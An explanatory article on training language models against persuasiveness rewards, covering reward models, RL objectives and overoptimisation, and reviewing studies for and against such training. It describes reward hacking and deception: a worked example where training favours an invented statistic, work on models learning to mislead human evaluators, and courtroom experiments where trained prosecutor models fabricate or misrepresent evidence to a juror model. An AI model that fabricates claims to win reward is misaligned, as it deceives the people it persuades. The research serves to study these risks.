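# Training argument-writing models on persuasiveness rewards

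## How a model is trained to write arguments that score as persuasive

Persuasion means influencing what another person believes or does. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) add the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's condition that the target must remain free to choose, in *Must Read*, a survey of more than 150 papers on persuasion and computing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write persuasive text on request, which both health campaigners and propagandists can use. Developers can also train a model to persuade better. They score each argument the model writes by estimating how convincing it is, then adjust the model to make high-scoring arguments more probable.

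The writer model is the language model being trained. The receiver is the person or model whose belief an argument is meant to change, and a judge is a person or model that scores arguments or picks a winner between them. A persuasion reward is any training signal that rises as a text becomes more convincing.

Researchers disagree about what this kind of training produces. Some expect better arguments, reasoning that readers mostly prefer clear and well-supported ones. Others expect the writer model to learn fabrication and false certainty, because those convince people too. Some also hope that an opponent, a second model with an incentive to expose weak points, will deter the writer from such dishonesty. Much of this dispute depends on what the reward measures and how strongly the training optimizes for it.

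A model can learn to write arguments without a reward. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) gathered argumentative sentences from web pages and Reddit comments, tagged each with a topic, a stance and an aspect, and trained models to continue a tag such as "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" with a fitting sentence. Models trained this way learn what arguments against nuclear power look like, but nothing in their training favours strong arguments over weak ones. A persuasion reward adds that preference.

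### From an argument to a number

The reward has to be based on someone's reaction to an argument. Researchers have used crowd ratings, comparisons between two arguments, measured changes of opinion, and the responses of a receiver who takes part in the training.

One dataset of crowd ratings is IBM-Rank-30k, introduced in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). It contains 30,497 arguments of 35 to 210 characters, for and against 71 propositions such as the abolition of capital punishment. Ten annotators read each argument and answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it, exactly as written, in a speech on that side of the topic. They were told to set their own opinions aside.

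Gretz and colleagues turned ten votes into a score between 0 and 1 by weighting each annotator by reliability, which is the annotator's average agreement with other annotators beyond chance. The score is the summed reliability of the annotators who voted yes, divided by the summed reliability of everyone who voted. A complaint that payday loans charge high interest and trap people in debt scored 1, while a contribution that did little more than agree with banning such loans scored 0.09. A neural network can then learn to predict these scores from the text of unrated arguments, and its predictions can serve as a reward.

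These labels are noisy. Annotators' average agreement on the quality question was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument took. Gretz and colleagues consider the low figure acceptable for such a subjective question. When they split each argument's ten votes into two halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.42. When two arguments' scores differed by more than 0.75, a fresh group of annotators always preferred the higher-scoring one, but fewer than 1% of pairs differed by that much. When the difference was 0.25 or less, the fresh group agreed with the scores about two-thirds of the time. The unreliability of small differences matters because training acts on them as well as on large ones.

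Comparisons avoid one source of this noise, since two annotators may have different ideas of what is good enough to recommend and still agree on which of two arguments is better. Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych released about 16,000 pairs of arguments for this purpose in 2016. To get a score from comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers argument A to argument B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

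P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for fitting a reward model to such data. For a prompt x, a winning text y_w and a losing text y_l, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the comparisons. If the reward model gives both texts the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the winner two points ahead, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it puts the winner two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Fitting the model therefore pushes winners and losers apart. Adding a constant to every score on the same prompt changes nothing, so no particular value of the reward means "sound". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, makes a related point: the chosen answer in a pair is often just the better of the alternatives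 on offer, and every one of them may be wrong.

Because a reader can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it, some researchers have measured belief change directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the UK how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a language model instructed to persuade them. Belief change was the difference between the two answers. The researchers then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict belief change from the dialogue up to a given point. The reward is this model's prediction of how much the next reply will change someone's belief.

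When a receiver responds to arguments during training, the reward can be based on its response instead of a forecast. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a courtroom game built from the records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The writer model plays the prosecutor, using a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays the juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The writer's reward is the juror's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The juror is a model because training produces more drafts than human jurors could read. How well such simulated audiences stand in for people is a separate question.

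None of these rewards checks whether an argument is true. A crowd rating measures how willing people are to pass an argument on, a comparison records which text a judge liked more, and a belief shift measures how far a survey participant or a model acting as a juror moves on a scale. Wei and colleagues had a judge model search the prosecutor's speeches for claims missing from the evidence list, but in the basic version of the game its findings did not affect the reward. A false claim lowers the score only if the reader spots it and thinks less of the argument as a result.

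### From the number to a changed model

Developers rarely maximise a reward by itself. The usual objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the writer model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The first term is the average reward of the writer's texts. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the writer has drifted from π_ref. To estimate it, one samples texts from the writer, takes the logarithm of each text's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and averages the results. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on texts like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the writer may end up producing only a handful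 of high-scoring outputs. According to Lambert, most implementations still used a penalty of this type in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible writer is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution π_opt. Some rearrangement turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The term with Z does not depend on the writer, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is at its highest when π equals π_opt. In words, training takes each text's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

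For example, suppose a writer model can produce only three arguments for lowering a speed limit. The first presents sound evidence and admits its limits, the second presents the same evidence with full confidence, and the third cites a statistic the model made up. Suppose also that readers find the third most convincing.

| Argument | Reward | Probability at the start | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
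|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, hedged | 0.60 | 60% | 23% | 3% |
| Sound, confident | 0.70 | 35% | 37% | 11% |
| Invented statistic | 0.90 | 5% | 39% | 86% |

At β = 0.1, the three multipliers are e^6, e^7 and e^9, or roughly 403, 1,097 and 8,103. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 242, 384 and 405, and dividing each product by their total gives the percentages in the table. The average reward rises from 0.65 at the start to 0.76 at β = 0.1 and 0.87 at β = 0.05, which would look like steady progress to an engineer who watched only the average.

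Training changes the odds between two arguments according to the difference in their rewards. The argument with the invented statistic has a reward 0.30 higher than the hedged argument, so training multiplies its odds against the hedged argument by e^(0.30/β). This factor is about 20 at β = 0.1, and halving β squares it, to about 403. As β decreases, the confident version first gains a little share and then loses most of it, although its reward stays the same.

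The penalty applies to any text the starting model was unlikely to write, whether false or merely original, so it protects against fabrication only to the extent that the model rarely fabricated to begin with. If the model in the example had started by inventing a statistic in one of every 2,000 arguments instead of one in 20, it would end up inventing one in under 1% of arguments at β = 0.1 and in about 6% at β = 0.05. The example assumes that readers reward invented statistics more than sound arguments, and experiments would have to test whether real readers do.

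A real writer model can produce far too many texts for anyone to list them and compute Z, so developers use several indirect methods to approximate the solution.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the traditional choice. The writer produces arguments, the reward model scores each finished text, and a third network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each word. PPO makes the words of a text more probable if the text scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. It also clips each update, which removes any benefit from changing a word's probability by more than a small proportion at once. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward at each word.

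*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for training on mathematical problems. GRPO drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the writer and uses a lot of memory. Instead, the writer produces a group of texts for the same prompt, and each text's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four arguments with rewards of 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 have an average of 0.70 and get signals of about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. Only the last argument becomes more probable, even if it contains the invented statistic. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors with GRPO. Every speech in a group faces a juror with the same initial belief, so subtracting that belief from the reward doesn't change the ranking, and the writer in effect learns to maximise the juror's final belief.

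Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh text. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward is expressed through the writer's own probabilities: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the reward of a losing text from that of a winning one. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

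loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

which a developer can minimise on a fixed set of comparisons, much as one would train any classifier. Lambert reports that in several controlled comparisons DPO came out slightly behind reinforcement learning, and that developers of leading models use it widely anyway because it is simple.

Rejection fine-tuning is even simpler. The writer produces many texts per prompt (successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more), a reward model ranks them, and the developer trains the writer to imitate the best. *DeepSeekMath* used this method for mathematics by keeping the correct answers. Arguments about public policy have no answer key, so the persuasion reward alone determines which texts are kept.

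Best-of-k selection leaves the writer model unchanged. The writer produces k candidates, and the reward model picks the one to send. Hackenburg and colleagues used their belief-change predictor this way, choosing among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn in one study and among 20 in another. Selection alone can have a large effect. In the speed-limit example, the reward model picks a draft with an invented statistic whenever there is one. If the writer invents a statistic in 5% of its drafts, the reply sent will contain one about 46% of the time with 12 candidates and about 64% of the time with 20.

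Only PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning in the strict sense, where a model acts, receives a reward, changes, and acts again. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as free of reinforcement learning. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate filtered samples, although the distinction is less clear if the developer keeps drawing new samples from the updated writer. In *DeepSeekMath*, that online version did about as well as the ordinary one early in training and clearly better later, when the model being trained had diverged from the one that produced the original samples. The distinction is relevant to persuasion because a writer that trains on its own new output can find by chance a tactic absent from the original data, receive a high reward for it, and use it more often.

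### When the score and the goal come apart

The designers of a persuasion reward presumably want good arguments, and the reward is a stand-in for that. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training against a model of human preferences.)

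The true objective is what the designers want, such as a correct answer or a sound argument. Checking whether an answer meets it tends to take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every training example. In practice, developers can collect human approval from individuals who are short of time, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human approval, usually a reward model, and it inherits the weaknesses of the approvals it was fitted to.

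Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving the true objective, or while damaging it. Many of the well-known cases are harmless because anyone can see them. Wen and colleagues list a boat in a video game that circled to hit the same target for points, and a summarising model whose barely readable summaries scored well on a measure of word overlap. Human approval stayed low in both cases, and a developer who looked at the output would have known to reject it.

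Persuasive writing is harder to check this way. If a reward model has learned from its human labellers to score confident rhetoric highly, text that exploits the reward model is likely to impress people as well. Training reward and human approval would then both rise without any improvement in the true objective. Wen and colleagues later tested this possibility with human evaluators. In the speed-limit example, the worst of the three arguments, the one with the invented statistic, gets the highest reward and, by assumption, convinces the most readers.

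*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of how quickly a stand-in for human judgement fails as a model is optimised against it. The researchers worked with GPT-3 models at OpenAI. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the comparisons, optimised a writing model against a proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

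The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization. They found that simple formulas describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Writing a and b for constants that they fitted separately for each method:

best-of-k selection: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

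reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b for best-of-k selection and where log d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

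Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-k selection for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

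Random noise in the proxy score explains part of the shortfall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise, then picking the texts with the highest proxy scores means picking some of them for their noise. With normally distributed scores, the expected gain in gold score is the gain in proxy score multiplied by the gold score's share of the proxy score's variance. This can explain a gold gain smaller than the proxy gain but not a decline, because a fixed fraction of a rising number also rises. Either the noise didn't fit these assumptions, or the writing model was finding texts that the proxy misjudged more systematically.

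Later work has extended these curves. Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic alternative. Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain over the starting writer can be no larger than

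σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ (here a standard deviation) is the spread of true rewards across texts, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all texts that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The practical advice that follows is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL, and a writer that drifts further than the data support is mostly exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

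These curves show only part of what can go wrong with a persuasion reward. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments was itself trained to predict human preferences, so a high gold score means that people would probably approve of the text. More comparisons and larger reward models bring the training reward closer to human approval. But if people approve of an invented statistic, a better reward model will predict that approval more accurately, and training will more reliably reward the writing model for inventing one.

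## The case that persuasion rewards improve argument writing

Many texts exist to persuade. A charity appeal or vaccination campaign that persuades nobody has failed, however accurate it is. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a long dispute over whether persuasion mostly manipulates people or whether even people with a stake in the outcome supply useful information. Researchers who build persuasive models tend towards the second view. They also claim that developers can measure persuasiveness well enough to train on it, and that the training works.

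### Asking for donations

In an early test, *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot that asked people to donate part of their pay for an online task to Save the Children. They started from a language model trained on 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate. During reinforcement learning, the model proposed several replies at each point in these conversations. The human persuader's own reply earned the highest reward. A reply that used a recognised persuasion strategy, such as an emotional appeal, earned a medium reward, and one that repeated or contradicted earlier statements earned the lowest. Separately, an expert spent three hours marking which of the model's candidate replies were acceptable, and a second model learned to choose replies as the expert had.

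Fifty people talked to each version of the system, rated it and decided privately how much to donate. On a five-point scale, they rated the full system's persuasiveness at 2.98, compared with 2.72 for a version without the reinforcement learning step and 2.33 for the original model. But the full system raised only $0.53 per person, with 61% of people donating, while the version without reinforcement learning raised $0.62, with 72% donating. With 50 people per version, that difference could be due to chance. The expert's demonstrations are more likely to have increased donations, since adding them to a version without reinforcement learning raised the average from $0.38 to $0.62.

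The system's reward did not depend on whether anyone was persuaded. Shi and colleagues thought that simulating a realistic donor would be as hard as building the persuader. They did not measure truthfulness, and they acknowledge that one of their sample dialogues contains an inaccurate statement.

Large language models have since made donors easier to simulate. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes a more recent donation system in which the writing model chooses among 27 persuasion strategies. The model earns reward as the simulated person moves towards donating and loses reward if that person changes their mind.

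### Rewarding appropriate language

An argument full of insults may never get a hearing, so some researchers reward the tone and clarity that persuasion depends on. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained a model to rewrite posts from online discussions. They count an argument as inappropriate if, for example, it relies on toxic emotions or its meaning is unclear. Their reward was

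reward = α · similarity + (1 − α) · appropriateness

minus a KL penalty. A classifier fitted to human labels supplied the appropriateness score, and an automatic measure compared the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original. Raising α makes the writer more faithful to the author, and lowering it makes the writer more polite.

The researchers tested several weightings on 225 inappropriate arguments and hired five native English speakers to rewrite the same arguments by hand. Fifteen other people then compared the results in pairs. They ranked the model trained on appropriateness alone first for 45% of the arguments, the human rewrites first for 20%, and the untrained model first for 3%. This is some of the best evidence on the builders' side, because human judges preferred the trained model's rewrites to those written by people.

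The winning model also preserved the original meaning least well. Evaluators scored it 2.65 out of 5 on this measure, compared with 3.48 for the human rewrites and 4.17 for the untrained model. In rare cases, they complained that a rewrite had neutralised or reversed the original stance, sometimes by changing a single word. Ziegenbein and colleagues did not investigate whether the rewrites contained invented facts. They note that their evaluators judged as readers, and that the author of a post might have judged differently.

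Two years later, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the writing model closer to the original text by rewarding individual edits. Three automatic tests check that each edit preserves its sentence's meaning, does not make the sentence less fluent, and has a pattern of additions and deletions similar to human edits. The model receives one reward for the share of its edits that pass all three tests and another for the appropriateness of the whole argument with only those edits applied.

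Training raised the share of edits that passed the three tests from 54% to 67%. After one round of editing, the classifier rated 42% of the arguments appropriate, barely more than the untrained model's 40%. A version trained on appropriateness alone reached 90%, but only 32% of its edits passed the three tests. When the researchers ran the full version on its own output for 11 rounds, the share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but the text drifted steadily away from its original meaning.

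Three native speakers compared the versions of 100 arguments for overall quality. The 11-round version came first in 82% of cases and the one-round version in 9%. Readers again preferred text that differed somewhat from what its author meant, and again nobody checked its factual accuracy. The results support the claim that a reward can produce arguments people like better, but they are weaker evidence that the improved text is still its author's argument.

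### Training against a simulated receiver

A more direct approach rewards the writer when a receiver changes its mind. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained writer models with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The receiver was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model instructed to start out opposed to the claim. In the main tests, the writer and receiver each took three turns.

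After each of its turns, the receiver reports its attitude to the claim on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the receiver also rates the opposite claim. The two ratings give an agreement score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

The reward is the change in S divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

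if agreement rises: reward = (S_after − S_before) / (1 − S_before)

if agreement falls: reward = (S_after − S_before) / S_before

A writer that raises agreement from 0.25 to 0.50 earns a reward of 0.33, because it has covered a third of the remaining distance to 1. Raising agreement from 0.75 to 1 earns the full reward of 1, although the increase is also 0.25. Han and colleagues chose this scaling because they consider it harder to strengthen agreement that is already high.

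Two smaller terms in the reward discourage the writer from gaming the conversation through repetition or length. One penalizes a turn when more than 10% of its eight-token sequences also appeared in the writer's earlier turns (a token is a word or part of a word). The other penalizes arguments longer than 200 tokens. Both penalties are weighted at a tenth, so copying an earlier turn word for word would subtract 0.09 from the total. The smallest possible gain in agreement adds at least 0.125, so a repeated argument that still moved the receiver would raise the total overall.

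The main novelty is a model of the opponent. Before arguing, the writer lists reasons someone might have for rejecting the claim. A small classifier then estimates how strongly the receiver holds each of the top three, and the writer is given these estimates when it plans its turn. The classifier picks the correct attitude out of five 60% of the time, compared with 40% for prompted GPT-4o. Without training, the Qwen writer did not benefit from this information, which changed its average effect on the training receiver from 8.4 points to 8.2.

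The table shows how many percentage points each writer shifted three receivers' agreement, averaged over three collections of claims. The writers were trained with only Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver.

| Writer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3B, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3B, with opponent model | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
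| Llama 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B, with opponent model | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

The Qwen writer with the opponent model averaged 17.5 points across all the tests, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o and 17.0 for DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as the Qwen writer. Training either writer to imitate the untrained model's successful conversations added less than one point. On this measure, small models learned from the reward to do something that larger models did not do unprompted.

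The Llama writer transferred well to new receivers, but the Qwen writer's results were mixed. Plain reinforcement learning made the Qwen writer worse against Phi-4 than it was before training, and the opponent model only brought it back to about where it had started. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen writer had partly learned what works on one particular receiver.

The change in style is better evidence for persuasion rewards than the scores are. When GPT-4o labelled the strategies in each writer's arguments, the trained Qwen writer sought common ground, answered objections in advance and made concessions more often than the untrained one. It used rhetorical flourishes and appeals to popularity less often, and evidence slightly more often. The reward did not specify these habits. The writer learned them because the receiver responded to them, as one would hope if persuading a reasonable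 listener requires reasonable arguments.

Other language models judged all of these gains. In the one human check, experts read 100 conversations and guessed the receiver's final attitude, and their guesses matched the attitude it reported 78% of the time. This suggests that the receiver's reported attitude fits what it said in the conversation, but it does not establish that the arguments would persuade a person. The prompt included an instruction to leave out unverified information, but the reward did not depend on whether the writer followed it, and Han and colleagues report no fact-checking.

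### Persuading without lying

In principle, a writer can persuade without saying anything false. Cheng and You base their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender commits in advance to a method of generating evidence. The receiver knows the method, sees the result and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, but the sender can still gain by choosing the method well.

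Suppose a regulator thinks a new bridge design has a 30% chance of being safe and will approve any design that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without evidence, the regulator rejects it. If the designer commits to a perfect test, the regulator approves the design 30% of the time. But the designer could instead commit to a lenient test that passes every safe design and three in seven unsafe ones. The design then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a design that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe. The regulator fully understands the lenient test and still approves twice as often as it would with a perfect one. The theory's main constraint is that the receiver's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its initial belief, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

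Cheng and You turned this into a training environment using about 2,700 claims from debate sites and similar collections. The writer was Llama-3.2-3B, and the receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, which rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The reward was the score of the receiver's stance after reading the argument minus the score expected from its prior belief.

Over three rounds of conversation, the average gain on this scale rose from 0.21 before training to 0.38 after it, with both PPO and GRPO. Single messages had almost no effect on the training receiver before or after training. The writer also improved against receivers not used in training. With PPO, its three-round gains rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B. But against the training receiver, it remained far behind stronger models that had no such training, including GPT-4o at 0.62, Claude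 3.7 Sonnet at 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1.27. The choice of receiver also affected the gain more than training did, since the untrained writer already scored 1.34 against Mistral-7B.

The study's 45 human raters read conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 argued with the Llama receiver, and assessed whether the receiver's opinion had changed in a reasonable way. They did not judge the trained writer. They approved of the direction of the change in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. This supports using the receiver as a stand-in for a sensible listener, but it does not show that the arguments persuaded the raters themselves.

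The training also lacks the commitment to a method of generating evidence that keeps the sender honest in the theory. The writer produces free text, so it can simply make claims. Yet the receiver is instructed that the sender "uses the information objectively, as long as it is informative". This gives the receiver a reason to trust the writer, even though the reward gives the writer no incentive to be trustworthy.

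Cheng and You did not measure whether the arguments were true, and in one of their examples an argument with a factual error earned a higher reward. The claim was that ice melts when sufficiently heated. The untrained writer gave a short, correct explanation, and the receiver stayed neutral. The writer trained with PPO gave a much longer one, which wrongly stated that the melting point rises as heating continues. The receiver moved towards support and credited the explanation of the melting process. This is a single conversation, so it does not show how often such errors are rewarded.

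### From attitudes to decisions

Sellers and fundraisers usually want a decision, and a reward for attitude change may not produce one. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the writer, a model with 4 billion parameters, earns half of the change in the receiver's belief at each turn. With that reward alone, it could keep making the receiver more favourable without ever asking for a decision, so it also earns a reward at the end of the conversation that depends on the outcome. The test covered 120 new scenarios, and the receiver was again a language model.

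*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real business conversations. The researchers work at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company, and their model negotiates prices for an online travel agency. It must follow a set procedure without overpromising or making things up. The reward combines three sources: a reward model fitted to preferences, a language model that judges qualities such as emotional tone and adherence to the procedure, and fixed rules that check numbers, formatting and forbidden statements.

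Three human experts gave the resulting dialogues an average rating of 4.63, which was 0.33 higher than for a version trained with ordinary GRPO. The company also tested the system on 9,653 real customer conversations. Compared with an older dialogue system based on recognising customers' intents, it raised the response rate by 12 percentage points and the success rate by 6 points. Zeng and colleagues presented the work in the industry track of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

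This is the strongest evidence that such training can be useful outside a simulation. But the live test compared a trained language model with an older kind of system, so some or all of the gain may come from using a language model rather than from the persuasion reward. The negotiator's reward is also unusual because it includes some protection against falsehood. A rule can check a quoted price against a database, but a claim about the effects of the minimum wage is much harder to check automatically.

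### Adding quality and truth to the reward

Little published work appears to train a model to write arguments directly on the score of a convincingness ranker, such as one fitted to the crowd ratings that Gretz and colleagues collected. Schiller and colleagues used such a ranker only to grade finished arguments. Their generated arguments averaged 0.71 or 0.76, depending on the source of the training text, and human-written ones averaged 0.75. The closest work is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who built a predictor of belief change from their large study of political persuasion and used it to select replies. Other researchers have trained models to avoid logical fallacies, which targets the quality of the reasoning more directly.

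Some recent systems do score accuracy. In *ARGUS* (2026), a language model rates each draft for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities, and the system keeps the draft with the highest overall score. This applies best-of-k selection to successive revisions and involves no training. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the writer, the final arguments scored between 3.94 and 4.17 for persuasiveness on three datasets and between 3.60 and 3.83 for factual accuracy. With an overall score, strong persuasiveness can also make up for weak factual accuracy.

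*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a reward that depends on truth from the start. The writer produces arguments for and against a factual claim, a fixed model scores each argument, and a formal rule combines the scores into an overall strength for the claim. The writer earns the maximum reward when that strength leads to the correct verdict, so a persuasive argument for the wrong side counts against the writer. The method works only for claims already known to be true or false.

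## The case that persuasion rewards teach deception

Most persuasion rewards don't depend on truth, so under them a lie scores as high as sound evidence that shifts belief equally far. Some dishonest moves, such as inventing a witness, can shift belief a long way. If a writer model finds dishonest moves more easily than honest ones that score equally well, it will drift towards dishonesty without being asked to lie, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

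This argument holds even if lies do not generally beat honest arguments. An honest advocate can choose which facts to reveal, which is the kind of persuasion Cheng and You had in mind, but a dishonest advocate can also make up facts the case lacks. Invention should therefore be most common where the facts are weak or the receiver is hard to convince.

### A courtroom with a fixed record

Testing the argument requires knowing which claims a writer made up. That is difficult in an open debate, where a writer can bring in any fact about the world. Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University chose the Old Bailey trials because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. Any evidence the prosecutor presents that has no basis in the list counts as a fabrication.

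The experiment used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a Qwen model with 35 billion. The prosecutors were trained for 100 steps of GRPO against either the neutral juror, which starts at 0.5, or the stubborn one, which starts at 0.1.

The instructions to the two sides affect how the results should be interpreted. The prosecutor is told to present the evidence that most increases the probability of conviction, and also to be honest. The juror cannot see the evidence list. It is told that the prosecutor may withhold evidence, but that any evidence the prosecutor does reveal "is always true". The stubborn juror is also told to hold out for overwhelming, specific and corroborated proof, though it has no way to check the evidence it receives.

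To track how the prosecutors argued, Wei and colleagues extended an existing list of persuasion techniques to 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts: false information (meaning fabrication), misrepresentation, rumours and false promises. The other seven put improper pressure on the receiver, for example by making threats, impersonating an authority or misstating the burden of proof. The 31 acceptable strategies include logical appeals and storytelling, but also time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and playing to confirmation bias, so a prosecutor can be fairly manipulative without using a misaligned strategy.

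Misrepresentation distorts real evidence. Suppose a witness saw a man of similar build to the defendant near a shop. A prosecutor who says the witness identified the defendant inside the shop is misrepresenting the testimony. A prosecutor who produces a second witness who isn't on the witness list is fabricating evidence.

The model that played the juror also audited the speeches, this time with access to the evidence list. For fabrication, it had to identify specific, checkable inventions: a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. Its instructions excluded exaggerations, unjustified inferences and doubtful cases, so the count should include only fairly clear inventions.

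### What the prosecutors learned

Training made both prosecutors much more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the 4B model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the 8B model's from 0.37 to 0.86. Both ended close to the largest possible shift of 0.9, and the juror's final belief averaged 0.96.

The juror's prompt tells it to update by Bayes' rule, which gives a sense of how much evidence these beliefs imply:

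odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the prosecutor's evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. A juror whose probability of guilt rises from 0.1 to 0.59, the 4B model's average before training, treats the evidence as about 13 times more probable under guilt. Moving from 0.1 to 0.96 takes a ratio of 216. The evidence lists stayed the same, so the increase had to come from better selection and presentation or from invention. An invented confession deserves a ratio of 1 if the prosecutor would produce it whether or not the defendant was guilty, so a juror who understood the prosecutor's habits would ignore it.

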